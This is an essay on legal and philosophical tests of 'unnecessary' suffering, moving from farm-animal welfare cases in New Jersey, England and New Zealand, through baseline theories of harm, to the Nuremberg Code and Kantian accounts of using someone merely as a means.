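The Red Cross doctors judged new weapons against the ones armies already used. Farm regulators often do something similar and accept whatever most farmers do to their animals. A judge who compares one farmer with the rest doesn't have to ask what that farmer wanted or how much his goal was worth. But if most farmers treat their animals badly, a farmer who does the same will meet the standard.

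### "Humane" and "routine" in New Jersey

In 1996 New Jersey's legislature told the state's Department of Agriculture to set standards for the "humane" raising and treatment of farm animals. Courts would presume that a farmer who followed the standards wasn't guilty of cruelty. The Department adopted its regulations in 2004. It defined "humane" as "marked by compassion, sympathy, and consideration for the welfare of animals", but exempted all "routine husbandry practices".

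The first draft defined these as techniques "commonly employed and accepted as necessary or beneficial". When critics objected, the Department changed the definition to techniques commonly taught by veterinary schools, land-grant colleges (public universities that teach agriculture) and the extension agents who advise farmers.

A coalition of animal protection groups, farmers and consumers challenged the regulations, and in *New Jersey Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals* (2008) the Supreme Court of New Jersey unanimously rejected the exemption for routine practices. Justice Hoens explained that Pennsylvania exempts "normal" farming from its cruelty law and Colorado exempts "accepted" practices, but New Jersey's legislators had chosen the word "humane", and the Department couldn't replace it with "routine". The Department had also let colleges across the country determine which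 practices qualified without checking what they taught, and it tried to collect their curricula only after the case had reached the Supreme Court. Bernard Rollin, an animal welfare expert who submitted a brief, argued that many of the techniques these colleges teach are meant to raise productivity and have nothing to do with welfare.

The judges declined to say which practices were humane, because they didn't think they knew better than the Department. They asked only whether it had evidence for what it allowed. It had almost none for letting dairy farmers cut off the lower part of a cow's tail, which it thought might improve udder health and milk quality. The American and Canadian veterinary associations had found that this did the cow no good and left her unable to flick away flies. Even the Department discouraged the practice, so the judges struck down the rule that allowed it.

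Castration, beak trimming and toe trimming in turkeys were harder to judge. The coalition argued that farmers need these procedures mostly because animals kept crowded together fight, peck and climb on each other. The judges accepted that the procedures benefit animals in those conditions. They wouldn't consider whether the crowding was justified, since the legislators hadn't addressed it.

The judges did object to the Department's safeguard, which required a "knowledgeable individual" to do the cutting in a way that would "minimize pain". Nobody had defined either phrase. The judges called the rule circular because it made a procedure humane if a knowledgeable individual performed it, and almost anyone could count as knowledgeable.

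The judges upheld the use of crates in which sows and veal calves can't turn around. Each side had cited scientific studies, and they thought the Department was entitled to balance the animals' welfare against the interests of farmers who depended on crates for their living. They also let farmers send cattle to slaughter even if the animals can't stand.

The judges didn't ban any practice. A farmer could still dock tails, but he could now be prosecuted for it, and the prosecution would have to prove that he had been cruel. The New Jersey Department of Agriculture's *Humane Treatment of Livestock* (2014) records that the Department later readopted the regulations with the amendments the court required.

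### Custom as a defence

English judges had refused to accept custom as an excuse for cruelty a century earlier. Papers Past's *The Show Day Case*, a newspaper report of a New Zealand judgment from 1916, describes the case. In 1913 Thomas Braithwaite offered a cow at Banbury market as a first-class milker. She had not been milked for 19 hours. The local magistrates found this cruel but acquitted him because an old local custom permitted it. On appeal, in *Waters v Braithwaite*, the Divisional Court told them to convict because a custom couldn't override an Act of Parliament.

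The New Zealand magistrate tried two dairy farmers for leaving their cows unmilked for 16 hours before an agricultural show. He accepted the English ruling and remarked that many acts people now call cruel were once "the ordinary and proper thing to do". But he acquitted the farmers because the prosecution hadn't proved that the cows were in pain, noting among other things that cows on many farms regularly go unmilked overnight. He was using ordinary practice as evidence about pain, and it is weak evidence because a common practice can still be painful. He partly conceded this when he said that the cow knows better than the farmer whether it hurts.

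Custom can also change the law. An EU transport rule that Britain kept after Brexit prohibited lifting animals by their legs, but workers who catch chickens for slaughter commonly carry them that way, and the government's codes of practice allowed it. The Animal Law Foundation, a charity, argued that the codes were unlawful. According to FarmingUK's *High Court to hear legal challenge over removal of chicken handling rules*, the government responded by amending the rule in July 2025 to bring the law into line with established industry practice. The foundation then challenged the government's consultation as unfair, and the High Court listed a hearing for February 2026.

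In The Justice Gap's *From sentient to silenced*, the foundation complained that the law adapts to suffering that is "widespread, routine, and economically embedded". The foundation was a party to the dispute, but the order of events supports its complaint in this instance. A statute overrode the custom in Braithwaite's case, but the law was changed to fit the chicken catchers' existing practice.

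### Necessary for what use?

Some of the groups that had brought the New Jersey case called the decision "monumental". In *A “Monumental” Decision?*, published on his website Abolitionist Approach, Francione called it a "road map" for drafting regulations that would mean as little as possible. He pointed out that the Department only had to look at what some colleges taught to restore its exemption, and define a few terms to restore the others. The judges had also declined to examine the confinement that made beak trimming useful.

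Francione had set out the general argument in *Animals, Property, and the Law* (1995). He argued that judges ask whether a treatment is necessary for an accepted use of an animal, but never whether the use itself is necessary. He attributed this to animals' status as property. Judges assume that owners know best how to use their property and won't damage a valuable animal without reason. As a result, the law prohibits only suffering that serves no accepted use, and a sensible owner would avoid most of that anyway.

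In *Introduction to Animal Rights* (2000), Francione imagined a man called Simon who burns a dog with a blowtorch because he enjoys it. Francione thought that people who condemn Simon but eat meat for pleasure can't explain how their conduct differs from his.

His account fits the New Jersey decision well. Trimming a hen's beak may be necessary to stop pecking in a crowded shed. The crowding may be necessary to produce eggs at a certain price, but people can live without eggs at that price, or without eggs at all. The judges could have questioned any of these ends, but they considered only the first, stopping the pecking.

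Courts do sometimes question the purpose of a farming practice. Mr Justice Hawkins asked whether having hornless cattle was worth the pain of dehorning, although he did not question raising cattle for beef. The Israeli Supreme Court refused to accept foie gras production as a reason for force-feeding geese. The line between a use and a treatment also depends on how we describe the use, as a British prosecution over veal calves shows.

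In 1984 Peter Roberts, the founder of Compassion in World Farming, prosecuted a veal farm in West Sussex for cruelty. MuchLoved's *Banning the veal crate*, a fellow campaigner's recollection, describes calves that spent their entire lives chained by the neck in crates, unable to turn round or take more than a step or two. They had only liquid feed, which kept their flesh pale. Roberts lost at trial and again on appeal in 1985, in *Roberts v Ruggiero*.

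If the use was producing veal, the liquid diet was a treatment, and the farmer could have fed the calves something else, but if the use was producing *white* veal, the diet was necessary for it. A judge who accepts established uses without question therefore has to decide how narrowly to describe them, and an industry with its own name for a product can more easily argue for a narrow description.

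In November 1986 an MP asked whether the case would change government policy. A minister replied that the government would go on encouraging high standards through regulations and codes, and had no plans to change this because of a private prosecution (Hansard, 1986). But according to Compassion in World Farming's *Peter's first victory for farm animals*, the publicity helped bring about a 1987 decision to ban veal crates in the UK from 1990, and a ban across Europe took effect in 2007. Being kept in a crate was as bad for a calf in 1985 as it would have been in 1991, after the UK ban. What had changed was the minimum standard, which lawmakers could raise but Roberts couldn't by prosecuting one farmer who kept calves as other veal farmers did.

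### Chickens that grow too fast

A British case that ended in December 2024 concerned a rule that doesn't mention the farmer's reasons. Breeders have selected meat chickens that reach slaughter weight sooner and so cost less to produce. The RSPCA says that more than 90 per cent of the billion-plus chickens reared for meat in the UK each year are fast-growing, and that these birds risk lameness and heart conditions (Webb, 2026, *Row breaks out over 'disastrous' chicken welfare plan*).

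Paragraph 29 of a schedule to England's farm welfare regulations of 2007 forbids farmers to keep an animal unless they can reasonably expect, given its genes or physical characteristics, that keeping it won't harm its health or welfare. The Humane League UK, a charity, argued that the government had misread this paragraph when it permitted fast-growing breeds in its code of practice. Cranston (2023) dismissed the claim in *The Humane League UK v Secretary of State*, and the charity appealed.

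It lost again. But the official summary of the Court of Appeal's *Humane League UK v Secretary of State* (2024) sets out an interpretation of paragraph 29 that is unusually strict:

- The comparison is with animals of the same species that breeders haven't bred in the same way.
- The rule covers only harm that farmers can't remove by improving the animal's surroundings.
- The harm needn't be obvious or severe, but minor and short-lived effects don't count.
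- Nobody may balance the harm against higher productivity.

Lord Justice Snowden added that welfare could not be "traded off against the economic interests of farmers", according to BBC News' *No ban on 'Frankenchicken' breeds, court rules*. The New Jersey judges, by contrast, had let the Department weigh farmers' livelihoods against a sow's need to turn around. British courts must also consider purpose and proportionality when applying section 4 of the 2006 Act.

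The judges didn't decide whether keeping fast-growing chickens breaks the rule, because the two sides disputed the scientific trials. The Humane League UK called the ruling a breakthrough that it could use in future cases against the industry. Plant Based News' *Public Money Is Being Used To Buy Frankenchickens* reports that ministers have since supported a voluntary phase-out but say they aren't considering a ban. But eighteen brands, including some of the UK's largest fast food chains, had left a scheme that committed them to slower-growing birds, Webb reports.

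Adrian Knoetze, a poultry vet who backed those companies, argued that concentrating on breeds could distract people from shed conditions, training and management. That may be true of welfare campaigns, but under the Court of Appeal's interpretation it isn't a defence to a charge under paragraph 29, which covers only problems that good management can't fix.

An earlier case shows how much the result can depend on the baseline. The parents of meat chickens carry the genes for fast growth but have to live long enough to breed, so farmers restrict their feed. Compassion in World Farming took the government to court over this. The High Court noted in 2003 that the parties agreed the birds were hungry but disagreed about what hunger meant for them. According to a summary in InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental law, the claim failed because feeding the birds more would tend to damage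 their health, so a farmer who fed them enough to stay healthy wasn't breaking the rules. Changing the breed might be desirable, but that was a question of policy.

The hunger is the least harmful option if we take the breed as given, but it is avoidable if we compare these birds with slower-growing ones, which can eat more without becoming ill. The judges in 2024 required a comparison between breeds for paragraph 29, though a farmer who buys the chicks may have little influence over which breeds are on sale.

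The purpose of keeping the animal still matters somewhat, because paragraph 29 applies only to animals kept for farming. A sanctuary could keep a rescued chicken with the same bad legs, but a farmer can't escape the rule by having different goals from other farmers.

### One chicken and four baselines

A baseline could come from custom, welfare, what would have happened without the agent, or the best treatment available. Suppose a fast-growing chicken lives in an ordinary commercial shed and is lame for the last part of its life. Suppose we could also score how well its life goes for the bird itself, with 0 for a life that has as much good as bad in it. This bird scores −2. All the numbers are invented.

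| Baseline | What it means for this bird | Baseline score | Shortfall | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customary practice | Another ordinary shed | −2 | None | Nothing unnecessary |
| What would have happened without the farmer | A worse shed down the road | −4 | None | Nothing unnecessary |
| A life worth living | At least as much good as bad | 0 | 2 | Some suffering unnecessary |
| Best treatment available | A spacious, well-run farm | 3 | 5 | More suffering unnecessary |

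The bird meets the customary baseline because its score is typical. If every farmer packed in twice as many birds and the typical score fell to −5, the baseline would fall too, and the birds would still meet it. Only farmers who treat their birds worse than other farmers do can fail this test. A customary baseline gives farmers fair warning of what could get them prosecuted, which is a respectable reason for using it in criminal law, but it can't establish whether the chicken had to suffer.

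Many philosophers define harm by what would have happened without the act. This works for the steer in the pasture. The burn leaves a bleeding steer better off than if nobody had come, and a healthy steer worse off, whether a vet or a sadist holds the iron. For the chicken, however, the answer depends on who would have bought it instead. Every farmer in the district except the worst could say that a worse farmer would have bought the bird, and the worst might say that somebody else would have run his shed the same way. By this definition, none of them would then have caused unnecessary suffering, even if all their birds were lame.

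If the whole industry had never existed, the chicken wouldn't have existed either. The philosopher Derek Parfit called the general difficulty the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). When an act determines who will exist, it seems to make nobody worse off, as long as their lives are worth living. A breeder could use this as a defence, since a slower-growing chicken would have been a different chicken. The Court of Appeal's version of paragraph 29 avoids the problem because it compares the bird with other chickens and doesn't require that this particular bird could have been one of them.

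In 2009 the Farm Animal Welfare Council, which advised the British government, proposed that every farm animal should have at least a life worth living. This baseline depends on the animal's own experience, so neither farming custom nor conditions on other farms can lower it. But it concerns the animal's whole life. A steer that has had two good years on grass can have a life worth living even if a sadist burns it once for fun. The baseline would therefore allow the sadist's burn as well as the rancher's and the vet's, so we would need another baseline to judge single acts.

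The Council's older standard, the Five Freedoms of 1993, covers particular kinds of suffering. It lists freedom from hunger and thirst; freedom from discomfort; freedom from pain, injury and disease; freedom from fear and distress; and freedom to behave normally. Köllen and Schneeberger explain that the Council meant these freedoms to protect animals from "unnecessary suffering", but that other writers regard them as ideals no farm can fully achieve. These writers would read "free from" as "as free as possible from", and how free a chicken can be from discomfort depends on how much the farmer can spend.

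The same difficulty arises if the baseline is the best treatment available. A farmer could keep six chickens in a heated barn with a vet on call. If that counts as available, almost every farm animal in the world suffers unnecessarily, and so do many pets. If it doesn't count because nobody would buy chicken at the price he would have to charge, we have assumed that the farmer may aim to sell chicken at a price people will pay. The baseline then includes his goal, or at least a goal he shares with other farmers.

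### Default utility

In "A Causal Analysis of Harm" (2022), Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern give a formal definition of harm that includes a baseline. They wanted regulators to be able to apply it to autonomous systems, such as self-driving cars, but it works equally well for farmers.

Let u(o) be how good an outcome o is for the individual concerned, and let d be a default utility, the level below which that individual counts as doing badly. In outline, an act that leads to o harms the individual if both of these are true:

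1. u(o) < d.
2. The act, rather than some alternative, caused o rather than a better outcome o′, so that u(o) < u(o′).

The causal condition relies on Halpern's earlier work on causation, which can count an act as a cause even if something else would have brought about the same result. A gunman therefore harms his victim even if a second gunman was ready to fire a moment later.

The default deals with a different problem, which the philosopher Ben Bradley illustrates with an example. Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been happier with the clubs, so if harm were just being worse off than one might have been, Batman would have harmed him. Most people think he didn't. The new definition agrees, because Robin is no worse off than his default, which doesn't include the clubs. If Batman had taken clubs that belonged to Robin, we would set the default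 higher and call it harm.

Suppose the chicken's alternative is the well-run farm, where it would have scored 3. The farmer's choice of an ordinary shed caused it to score −2 instead, so the causal condition holds. With the bird, the shed and the farmer's alternatives fixed, whether there is harm depends only on d. There is harm if d is 0 or 3, but not if d is −2, as custom suggests, because the bird's score is then equal to d rather than below it.

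Under the causal condition, people who couldn't have done better don't count as having done harm, even when the default is high. Suppose a rescuer takes in a chicken whose heart is already failing and gives it the best care anyone could, but the bird still scores only 1. Even with d at 3, the rescuer hasn't harmed it. The causal condition serves as the least-harmful-means test, while d is the baseline.

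Beckers and his co-authors treat d as an input to the model, so someone has to choose it before the definition can be applied. That is reasonable, since a surgeon owes a patient more than a passing stranger does. But it allows the kind of dispute that arose in New Jersey. The maker of a self-driving car might set d by the injuries that human drivers usually cause, while an injured passenger might set it by the safest car on the market. They could agree about everything that happened in the crash and still disagree about whether the car harmed the passenger.

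### Choosing the baseline

Once someone has fixed d, a farmer can't change the verdict by describing his goals more narrowly. The verdict is the same whether he is kind, greedy or cruel, which the least-harmful-means test could not achieve. But it then depends on who fixes d, and why. A farmer who could set d himself would choose −2 or lower.

Most of the possible baselines depend on somebody's goals. Customary practice reflects what farmers want and what shoppers will pay, so a baseline set by custom resembles the opinion poll in the town of sadists, except that it counts only the goals of farmers and their customers. A baseline of what would have happened without the farmer depends on the goals of whoever would have replaced him. A baseline of the best treatment available depends on which costs he may refuse to bear. The exception is a baseline of a life worth living, which depends only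 on how the chicken fares.

A baseline drawn from the sufferer's welfare still requires a theory of welfare, but it can be applied without ranking the agent's ends. We have to decide, for example, whether being unable to run is bad for a chicken that isn't in pain. People who disagree about the value of cheap meat can still agree that a chicken is lame. Likewise, under the Court of Appeal's interpretation of paragraph 29, a judge needs evidence about the chickens' legs and hearts but none about profits.

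One could object that lawmakers still rank ends when they write a rule that no commercial advantage can excuse the harm. They put the chicken's welfare above every commercial end, and they do so in advance for every farmer. A defender could reply that the rule doesn't rank anything, but gives the animal a claim to a certain level of welfare. The size of the farmer's profit is then irrelevant, just as a thief can't defend himself by showing that he needed the money more than his victim did.

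This reply works as long as the rule has no exceptions. Suppose fast-growing chickens were the only way to feed a city in a famine. Someone who would keep the ban even then needs no ranking of ends, but few people would go that far. Anyone who makes an exception for the famine but not for cheaper chicken nuggets has judged that only the first end is important enough, and so relies on a ranking of ends, though a short one that most people would accept.

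The same question arises with smaller exceptions. Lord Justice Underhill thought that paragraph 29 shouldn't apply if only an insignificant proportion of a breed would suffer. Among a billion chickens a year, even one in a thousand is a million birds. Their suffering might be considered acceptable because no breed is free of disease, which is a fact about chickens, or because farming would otherwise be impossible, which assumes that farming is valuable.

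Changing the animal can also meet a welfare baseline. Köllen and Schneeberger mention proposals to use biotechnology to reduce farm animals' capacity to feel distress. If breeders produced a chicken that could feel neither pain nor frustration, it would meet any baseline defined by suffering, even if farmers left the shed unchanged. Some people would welcome that, but those who still objected would need a reason other than the chicken's suffering.

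## Experiments on people: consent and the ban on using someone merely as a means

One reason to object to breeding a chicken that feels nothing is that the farmer would still be treating it as a mere instrument. Many people would dismiss this objection for a chicken, but nearly everyone accepts it for a human being. The best-known statement of the objection in research ethics came after doctors in Nazi Germany experimented on concentration camp prisoners. At Dachau they kept men in tanks of icy water, some until they died, to learn how to revive German airmen who had come down in cold seas.

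Between December 1946 and August 1947 an American military tribunal in Nuremberg tried 23 doctors and officials for such experiments. It convicted 16 and sentenced seven of them to hang, according to *Nuremberg Code Establishes the Principle of Informed Consent*. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *The Doctors Trial*, several of the doctors argued that their work differed little from earlier American and German experiments, and that no international law distinguished legal from illegal experiments on people. Some also argued that the war made the experiments necessary because the results might save many soldiers.

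That plea could have been true in the bare sense of "necessary", if no gentler method would have taught the doctors as quickly how to revive frozen airmen. So the judges needed a standard that necessity alone couldn't satisfy. They set out ten conditions for experiments on people, building on six points that Leo Alexander, an American doctor working with the prosecution, had proposed in April 1947.

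### Ten conditions, with consent at the top

*The Nuremberg Code* (1947) begins with the usual defense of such experiments, that the results benefit society and nobody could get them in any other way. The judges turned this defense into the second of their ten conditions, and several of the others resemble tests from animal law and the law of war.

| Point of the Code | What it requires | The test it resembles |
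|---|---|---|
| 1 | The subject's voluntary and informed consent | Ban on using people merely as a means |
| 2 | Results that benefit society and that no other method can provide | Legitimate purpose and least harmful means |
| 4 | No unnecessary physical or mental suffering | Least harmful means |
| 5 | No experiment that researchers expect to kill or disable | Baseline |
| 6 | No more risk than the humanitarian importance of the problem warrants | Proportionality |

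A British court applying the Animal Welfare Act may weigh the Act's considerations against each other, so an important purpose can outweigh a good deal of pain. The Nuremberg judges, however, called consent "absolutely essential", so a valuable aim, a careful method and a small risk can't make up for its absence. The subject must also be free from force and deceit, know the experiment's purpose and dangers, and be able to stop if continuing seems impossible to them.

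The fifth point of the Nuremberg Code has an odd exception. It bans experiments that are expected to kill or disable someone, except perhaps when the researchers also serve as subjects. A doctor who risks his own life shows how much he values the result, but a fanatic would do the same. His willingness to die doesn't make the result worth anyone else's death.

The judges could have condemned the German experiments without the first point. They found that nobody had consented in any of the cases before them, but also that every experiment had involved "unnecessary suffering and injury" and that many had no adequate scientific reason. None of their findings against individual defendants mentioned the Code. They didn't have to decide the case of a careful doctor who freezes as few prisoners as possible, as gently as possible, and saves thousands of airmen. He might satisfy the second, fourth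 and sixth points, but he would still violate the first because the prisoners hadn't consented.

### Kant's formula and the word "merely"

Immanuel Kant gave an older, philosophical version of the first point in 1785, when he wrote that we must treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". This doesn't forbid all use of other people, as the philosopher Kerstein explains in *Treating Persons as Means*. Diners use waiters to get food, for example, and waiters use diners to get tips. Kant's example of *mere* use is a man who borrows money and promises to repay it, knowing that he won't. Kant says the lender cannot possibly agree to this treatment. Philosophers have drawn several incompatible definitions of mere use from that remark.

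Onora O'Neill defended the possible-consent account, on which we use someone merely as a means if they have no chance to prevent the use by refusing. Korsgaard, in *Fellow Creatures*, also takes Kant's "cannot" literally, because someone we force or deceive gets no opportunity to agree. The account covers the borrower and a mugger, but it also seems to cover a passer-by who resuscitates an unconscious jogger. We could restrict it to people who have *made* their victim unable to refuse, but then it would miss a man who assaults a woman whom a stranger has drugged.

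Other philosophers require actual consent. In Pauline Kleingeld's version, we use people merely as means unless we make it a principle to use them only with their actual consent. This rightly condemns the experiments on prisoners at Dachau, but it also condemns a doctor who tries an experimental treatment on an unconscious patient because nothing else could save the patient's life. It even condemns someone who moves so that a stranger's body keeps the sun out of her eyes.

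Derek Parfit, in *On What Matters* (2011), looked instead at the attitude of the person using someone. He suggested that we treat someone merely as a means if we regard them as a tool, ignore their well-being and moral claims, and would do to them whatever best served our aims. He then pointed out that a gangster may regard the woman who sells him coffee this way and still do nothing wrong when he pays for it.

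The accounts give different verdicts on medical experiments:

| Case | Possible consent | Actual consent | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor forces a prisoner into icy water and would do anything to him for a result | Merely a means | Merely a means | Merely a means |
| Another doctor does the same, but would stop before the prisoner died | Merely a means | Merely a means | Not merely a means |
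| A doctor tries the only treatment that might save an unconscious patient | Merely a means | Merely a means | Not merely a means |
| A volunteer agrees freely, and the researcher regards her as a tool | Not merely a means | Not merely a means | Merely a means |

The attitude account can't give an agent-independent test, because its verdict changes between the first two rows even though the doctors do the same thing to the prisoner and differ only in attitude. The consent accounts do better, since a kinder attitude or a nobler aim doesn't change their verdict, but they get the third row wrong. Prospect's *The philosophical necessity of animal rights* (2018) uses an informal definition that would correct this, on which treatment counts as mere use only if it is contrary to the person's own good and they couldn't possibly consent to it. On that definition, the doctor who tries to save the patient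 does nothing wrong, but we have to know what is good for the patient to say so.

Parfit also considered whether a person *could rationally* consent, meaning that they would have sufficient reasons to agree if the choice were theirs. He thought people often have sufficient reason to accept a serious loss to give others a much greater benefit. Kerstein objects that a surgeon might then kill a healthy patient to give his organs to five others without using him merely as a means, even if the patient was begging for his life. The same reasoning could apply to the man in the icy water if enough airmen would live. We would also have to ask whether it was good to send those airmen back to fight for Hitler, so on this account we must know how good the end is before we can say whether anyone was used merely as a means.

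Kerstein (2023) adds in *Notes to Treating Persons as Means* that Ronald Green's account, which depends on what the person could impartially accept, might have the same result. Fahmy (2023) avoids this result in *Never Merely as a Means* by defining mere use as use that violates a duty we owe the person. The prisoners were probably used in this way, but applying the definition requires a separate account of our duties.

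### Kant's rule for animal experiments

Kant didn't think that animals were ends in themselves. In an essay on the origins of human reason, he imagined the first time a man told a sheep that nature had given it its pelt for his use, not its own. But he still limited what people may do to animals. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), in a passage that Higher Philosophy's *Criticism* reprints, he says people may kill animals quickly and painlessly and give them work within their strength. He condemns agonising experiments "for the sake of mere speculation" when researchers could achieve the end without them.

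Kant's objection to painful experiments on animals is itself a necessity test. In the standard English translation, he objects to such an experiment if its purpose is merely speculative and there is another way to achieve it. That leaves open whether a scientist may torture a dog out of curiosity when there is no other way to satisfy it. In *A Kantian Case for Animal Rights*, Korsgaard (2012) interprets him more strictly, so that either condition is enough to rule out the experiment.

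In Kant's view, we owe this restraint to ourselves and not to the animals, because cruelty dulls the sympathy we need to deal with other people. Arthur Schopenhauer found it revolting that we should pity animals only as practice for pitying people. Kant's reason also makes the objection to cruelty depend on the agent's psychology. Burning a steer can't dull the sympathy of a sadist who has none left, yet the steer feels exactly what it would feel if a kinder person burned it.

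### Korsgaard's extension to animals

Korsgaard argues that Kant drew the wrong conclusion from his own premises. When a woman takes a pill for a headache, she treats relieving the pain as worthwhile and expects other people not to stop her. Her only reason may be that the pain is bad for her. She therefore claims that what is good or bad for her matters simply because she is a creature for whom things can be good or bad. Things can also be good or bad for a monkey, so she can't consistently make this claim for herself and reject it for the monkey.

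Kant excluded animals because they can't make moral laws or obey them. Korsgaard agrees that they can't, and that they therefore have no duties to us. But although only rational beings can make the claim behind the woman's choice, it doesn't follow that the claim is only about rational beings. We want many things for ourselves as animals, such as food, comfort and freedom from pain. Sebo (2014), in *A Critique of the Kantian Theory of Indirect Duties to Animals*, also argues that Kantian ethics leads to animal rights, and admits that he disagrees with Kant on this.

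The step from "good for me" to "good" is open to question. Godfrey-Smith (2021), in *Further Thoughts on Fellow Creatures*, notes that everyone could recognise something as good for anyone in my position without having any reason to pursue it themselves. If so, the woman hasn't committed herself to caring about the monkey's headaches, but she also hasn't given anyone else a reason to care about hers. The objection therefore threatens Kant's argument about people as much as Korsgaard's about animals.

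Korsgaard, in *Medical Research on Animals and the Question of Moral Standing*, concludes that painful, invasive or fatal experiments on animals are wrong, whatever they might cure. She also rejects the way review committees weigh harm against benefit. She argues that pain is bad because it is bad *for* someone. An experiment may be worse for a monkey and better for a patient, but there is no third creature for whom the two together are better. On this view, the exchange rate in the proportionality test doesn't measure anything, which is a more basic problem than the difficulty of setting it.

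Korsgaard (2011) acknowledges in *Interacting with Animals* that this position is controversial, because most people think we should save two lives rather than one if we can't save all three. She replies that it may still make sense to say we do more good by helping more individuals, as long as we do so without harming anyone. Giving the last dose of a painkiller to the patient in most pain would then be acceptable, but taking it from a patient who already has it would need some other justification.

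### Rights and Nozick's slogan

Tom Regan reached a similar conclusion about experiments without relying on Kant's theory of rational choice. He held that animals have rights for the same reason people do. Each of us is "the experiencing subject of a life" (quoted in Sebo), and our welfare matters to us whether or not we are useful to others. A laboratory monkey's life can go well or badly for the monkey, so Regan thought researchers may not treat it as a resource, even for a great benefit.

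Robert Nozick considered the compromise "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). We would sacrifice an animal for a greater total benefit, but not a person. Suppose a researcher could spare one monkey 41 units of pain by inflicting 40 on another. Under this compromise, he ought to do it. But he couldn't prick an unwilling person's finger, even to spare a million monkeys pain.

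Milburn (2017) shows in *Robert Nozick on nonhuman animals* that Nozick called the slogan "too minimal" and doubted that utilitarianism was adequate even for animals, although people often quote the slogan as his considered view. Nozick also thought that the extra benefits Americans got from eating meat didn't justify eating it.

The compromise still describes how many people think about research. Korsgaard calls it "simply inconsistent" to treat humans as sacrosanct but subject animals to a cost-benefit calculation. She points out that the same calculation could justify experiments on people, and that Peter Singer accepts this. But "inconsistent" is too strong if some difference between people and animals explains treating them differently. Nozick proposed such a difference. According to Essential Scholars (2022), he thought the ban on using people protects their capacity to shape their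 lives according to a plan, which lets a life have meaning.

A newborn baby doesn't have this capacity, although hardly anyone would include babies in the calculation. It also isn't clear why making plans should matter so much in deciding who may be hurt. Someone with plans has more to lose from an early death, but a burn hurts even when it doesn't interfere with any plan. Milburn suggests that a cow's attachment to her calf might give her life some meaning, in which case Nozick's own reasoning could protect her too.

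### Overriding necessity instead of defining it

If we extend the ban to animals, it clearly forbids the rancher and the sadist in the pasture example from burning a healthy steer, because both use it for ends that do it no good and it has no chance to refuse. The rancher can no longer justify the burn by saying that he wants a mark no thief can cut out, because neither the value of his end nor its wording matters under the ban. The vet may burn a bleeding steer, since it would presumably agree if it could understand what the burn was for.

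But we can't tell from these verdicts which suffering is necessary. The man in the icy water may suffer exactly as much as the doctor's end requires, and someone who accepts the ban can grant this and still forbid the experiment. Nor can we define unnecessary suffering as all and only the suffering that comes from using someone merely as a means. Suppose a volunteer freely agrees to a painful injection, and neither she nor the researcher notices a finer needle in the drawer. Some of her pain is unnecessary, though nobody has used her merely as a means. The Nuremberg judges therefore needed their fourth point, which requires experimenters to avoid unnecessary suffering, as well as their first, which requires consent.

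The ban also doesn't protect people who are harmed without being used. A pilot who bombs enemy soldiers may foresee that the explosion will kill nearby villagers. He doesn't need them there and gains nothing from their deaths, so on Kerstein's account he isn't using them, however many he kills. The same goes for field animals killed by a harvester.

Using someone also differs from pushing them out of the way. In Kerstein's example, an usher at a concert shoves a spectator aside to reach a child in danger of falling from a balcony. The usher treats the spectator as an obstacle, and would have been happier if she hadn't been there. A Finnish fisherman who shoots seals near his nets also treats them as obstacles, whereas an Inuit hunter who eats the seal and sells its skin uses it. Few people who care about seals would want a ban only on use, because it would restrict the hunter more than the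 fisherman, even if the fisherman leaves the seal to rot.

Kantians needn't accept it, because Kant also required us to treat people as ends, and we can fail to do that by ignoring them, even if we use nobody. But to decide how many villagers a pilot may kill for a given target, Kantians need a further principle. The obvious candidate is proportionality, which depends on what the target is worth.

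### Exceptions for catastrophe

Kant thought the ban had no exceptions. Kerstein describes a case in which we can save a million people from a nuclear explosion only by using one person without giving them a chance to refuse. Some philosophers think we should use that person. They hold that there is always a strong reason not to use someone merely as a means, but that preventing a large enough disaster can outweigh it.

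Suppose the ban can be overridden only when the benefit reaches some very high threshold. This differs from giving the victim's suffering a lot of weight. If we only multiplied the suffering by a large number, a fairly small benefit could justify a nearly painless injection without consent. With a threshold, even the mildest forced injection would require a benefit that reaches the threshold, so a researcher's goals would make no difference below that level.

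Above T they do, and somebody has to decide what counts towards B. If a million deaths are enough, we need to know whether a hundred billion headaches would be enough too. The defendants at Nuremberg could have argued that defeat was a catastrophe for Germany and that their research might help to prevent it. To answer them, we have to say that a German victory would have been worse. That is obviously true, but it is a judgment about their goal. An exception for catastrophe allows the defence that the first point of the Code excluded.

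Nozick saw the difficulty and wrote in a footnote that he hoped largely to avoid the question. Regan faced a version of it in his example of a lifeboat that has room for only four but carries four people and a dog. He thought the dog should go overboard because it would lose less by dying than any of the people would, even if a million dogs had to die. He denied that the example justified animal research, since the dog in the boat is already in danger, while researchers deliberately put healthy animals in danger. The distinction is fair, but to use it he still had to compare what a dog and a person lose by dying.

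Someone who wants the ban to hold whatever the value of the ends can side with Kant and refuse all exceptions, but must then let a million people die rather than use one person merely as a means. Most defenders of the ban would rather allow exceptions for a short list of disasters that almost everyone would recognise, and hope that real cases seldom come near the threshold for an exception.

### Why a constraint isn't a ranking of ends

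Ordinary research falls far short of the threshold, and in those cases the ban has an advantage over the other tests because it applies whatever the scientist's goal is. A scientist who wants to cure strokes and one who wants to be famous both need their volunteers' consent. If the volunteers refuse, neither scientist may proceed, so nobody has to decide whether a cure is worth more than fame.

Korsgaard finds a similar idea in Kant's political philosophy. In Kant's view, people may not force each other to do things in the name of what one person, a majority or even everybody considers good. They may use force only to protect someone's freedom. In the town of sadists, the others wouldn't be entitled to burn a man who objected, even if they all voted for it.

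A critic could answer that this just ranks freedom above medicine, knowledge and everything else. Nozick's work contains a good reply. If respect for consent were the most valuable end, we should bring about as much of it as possible. Suppose a camp doctor can prevent five forced experiments only by carrying out a sixth himself. If consent ranked above every other end, he should do it, because one violation is better than five, but the ban requires him to refuse. The ban limits what he may do to the person in front of him, and no ranking of outcomes would lead to the same choice, however high it placed consent.

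So the ban doesn't have to rest on a thick theory of ends, at least if it has no exceptions. It does rest on other substantive claims about who has standing, what counts as using them and when their agreement is valid. Kant and Korsgaard, for example, accept almost the same formula but disagree about whether it covers laboratory monkeys. They could settle that disagreement without saying anything about the value of a cure for strokes.

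### Suffering for the sufferer's own ends

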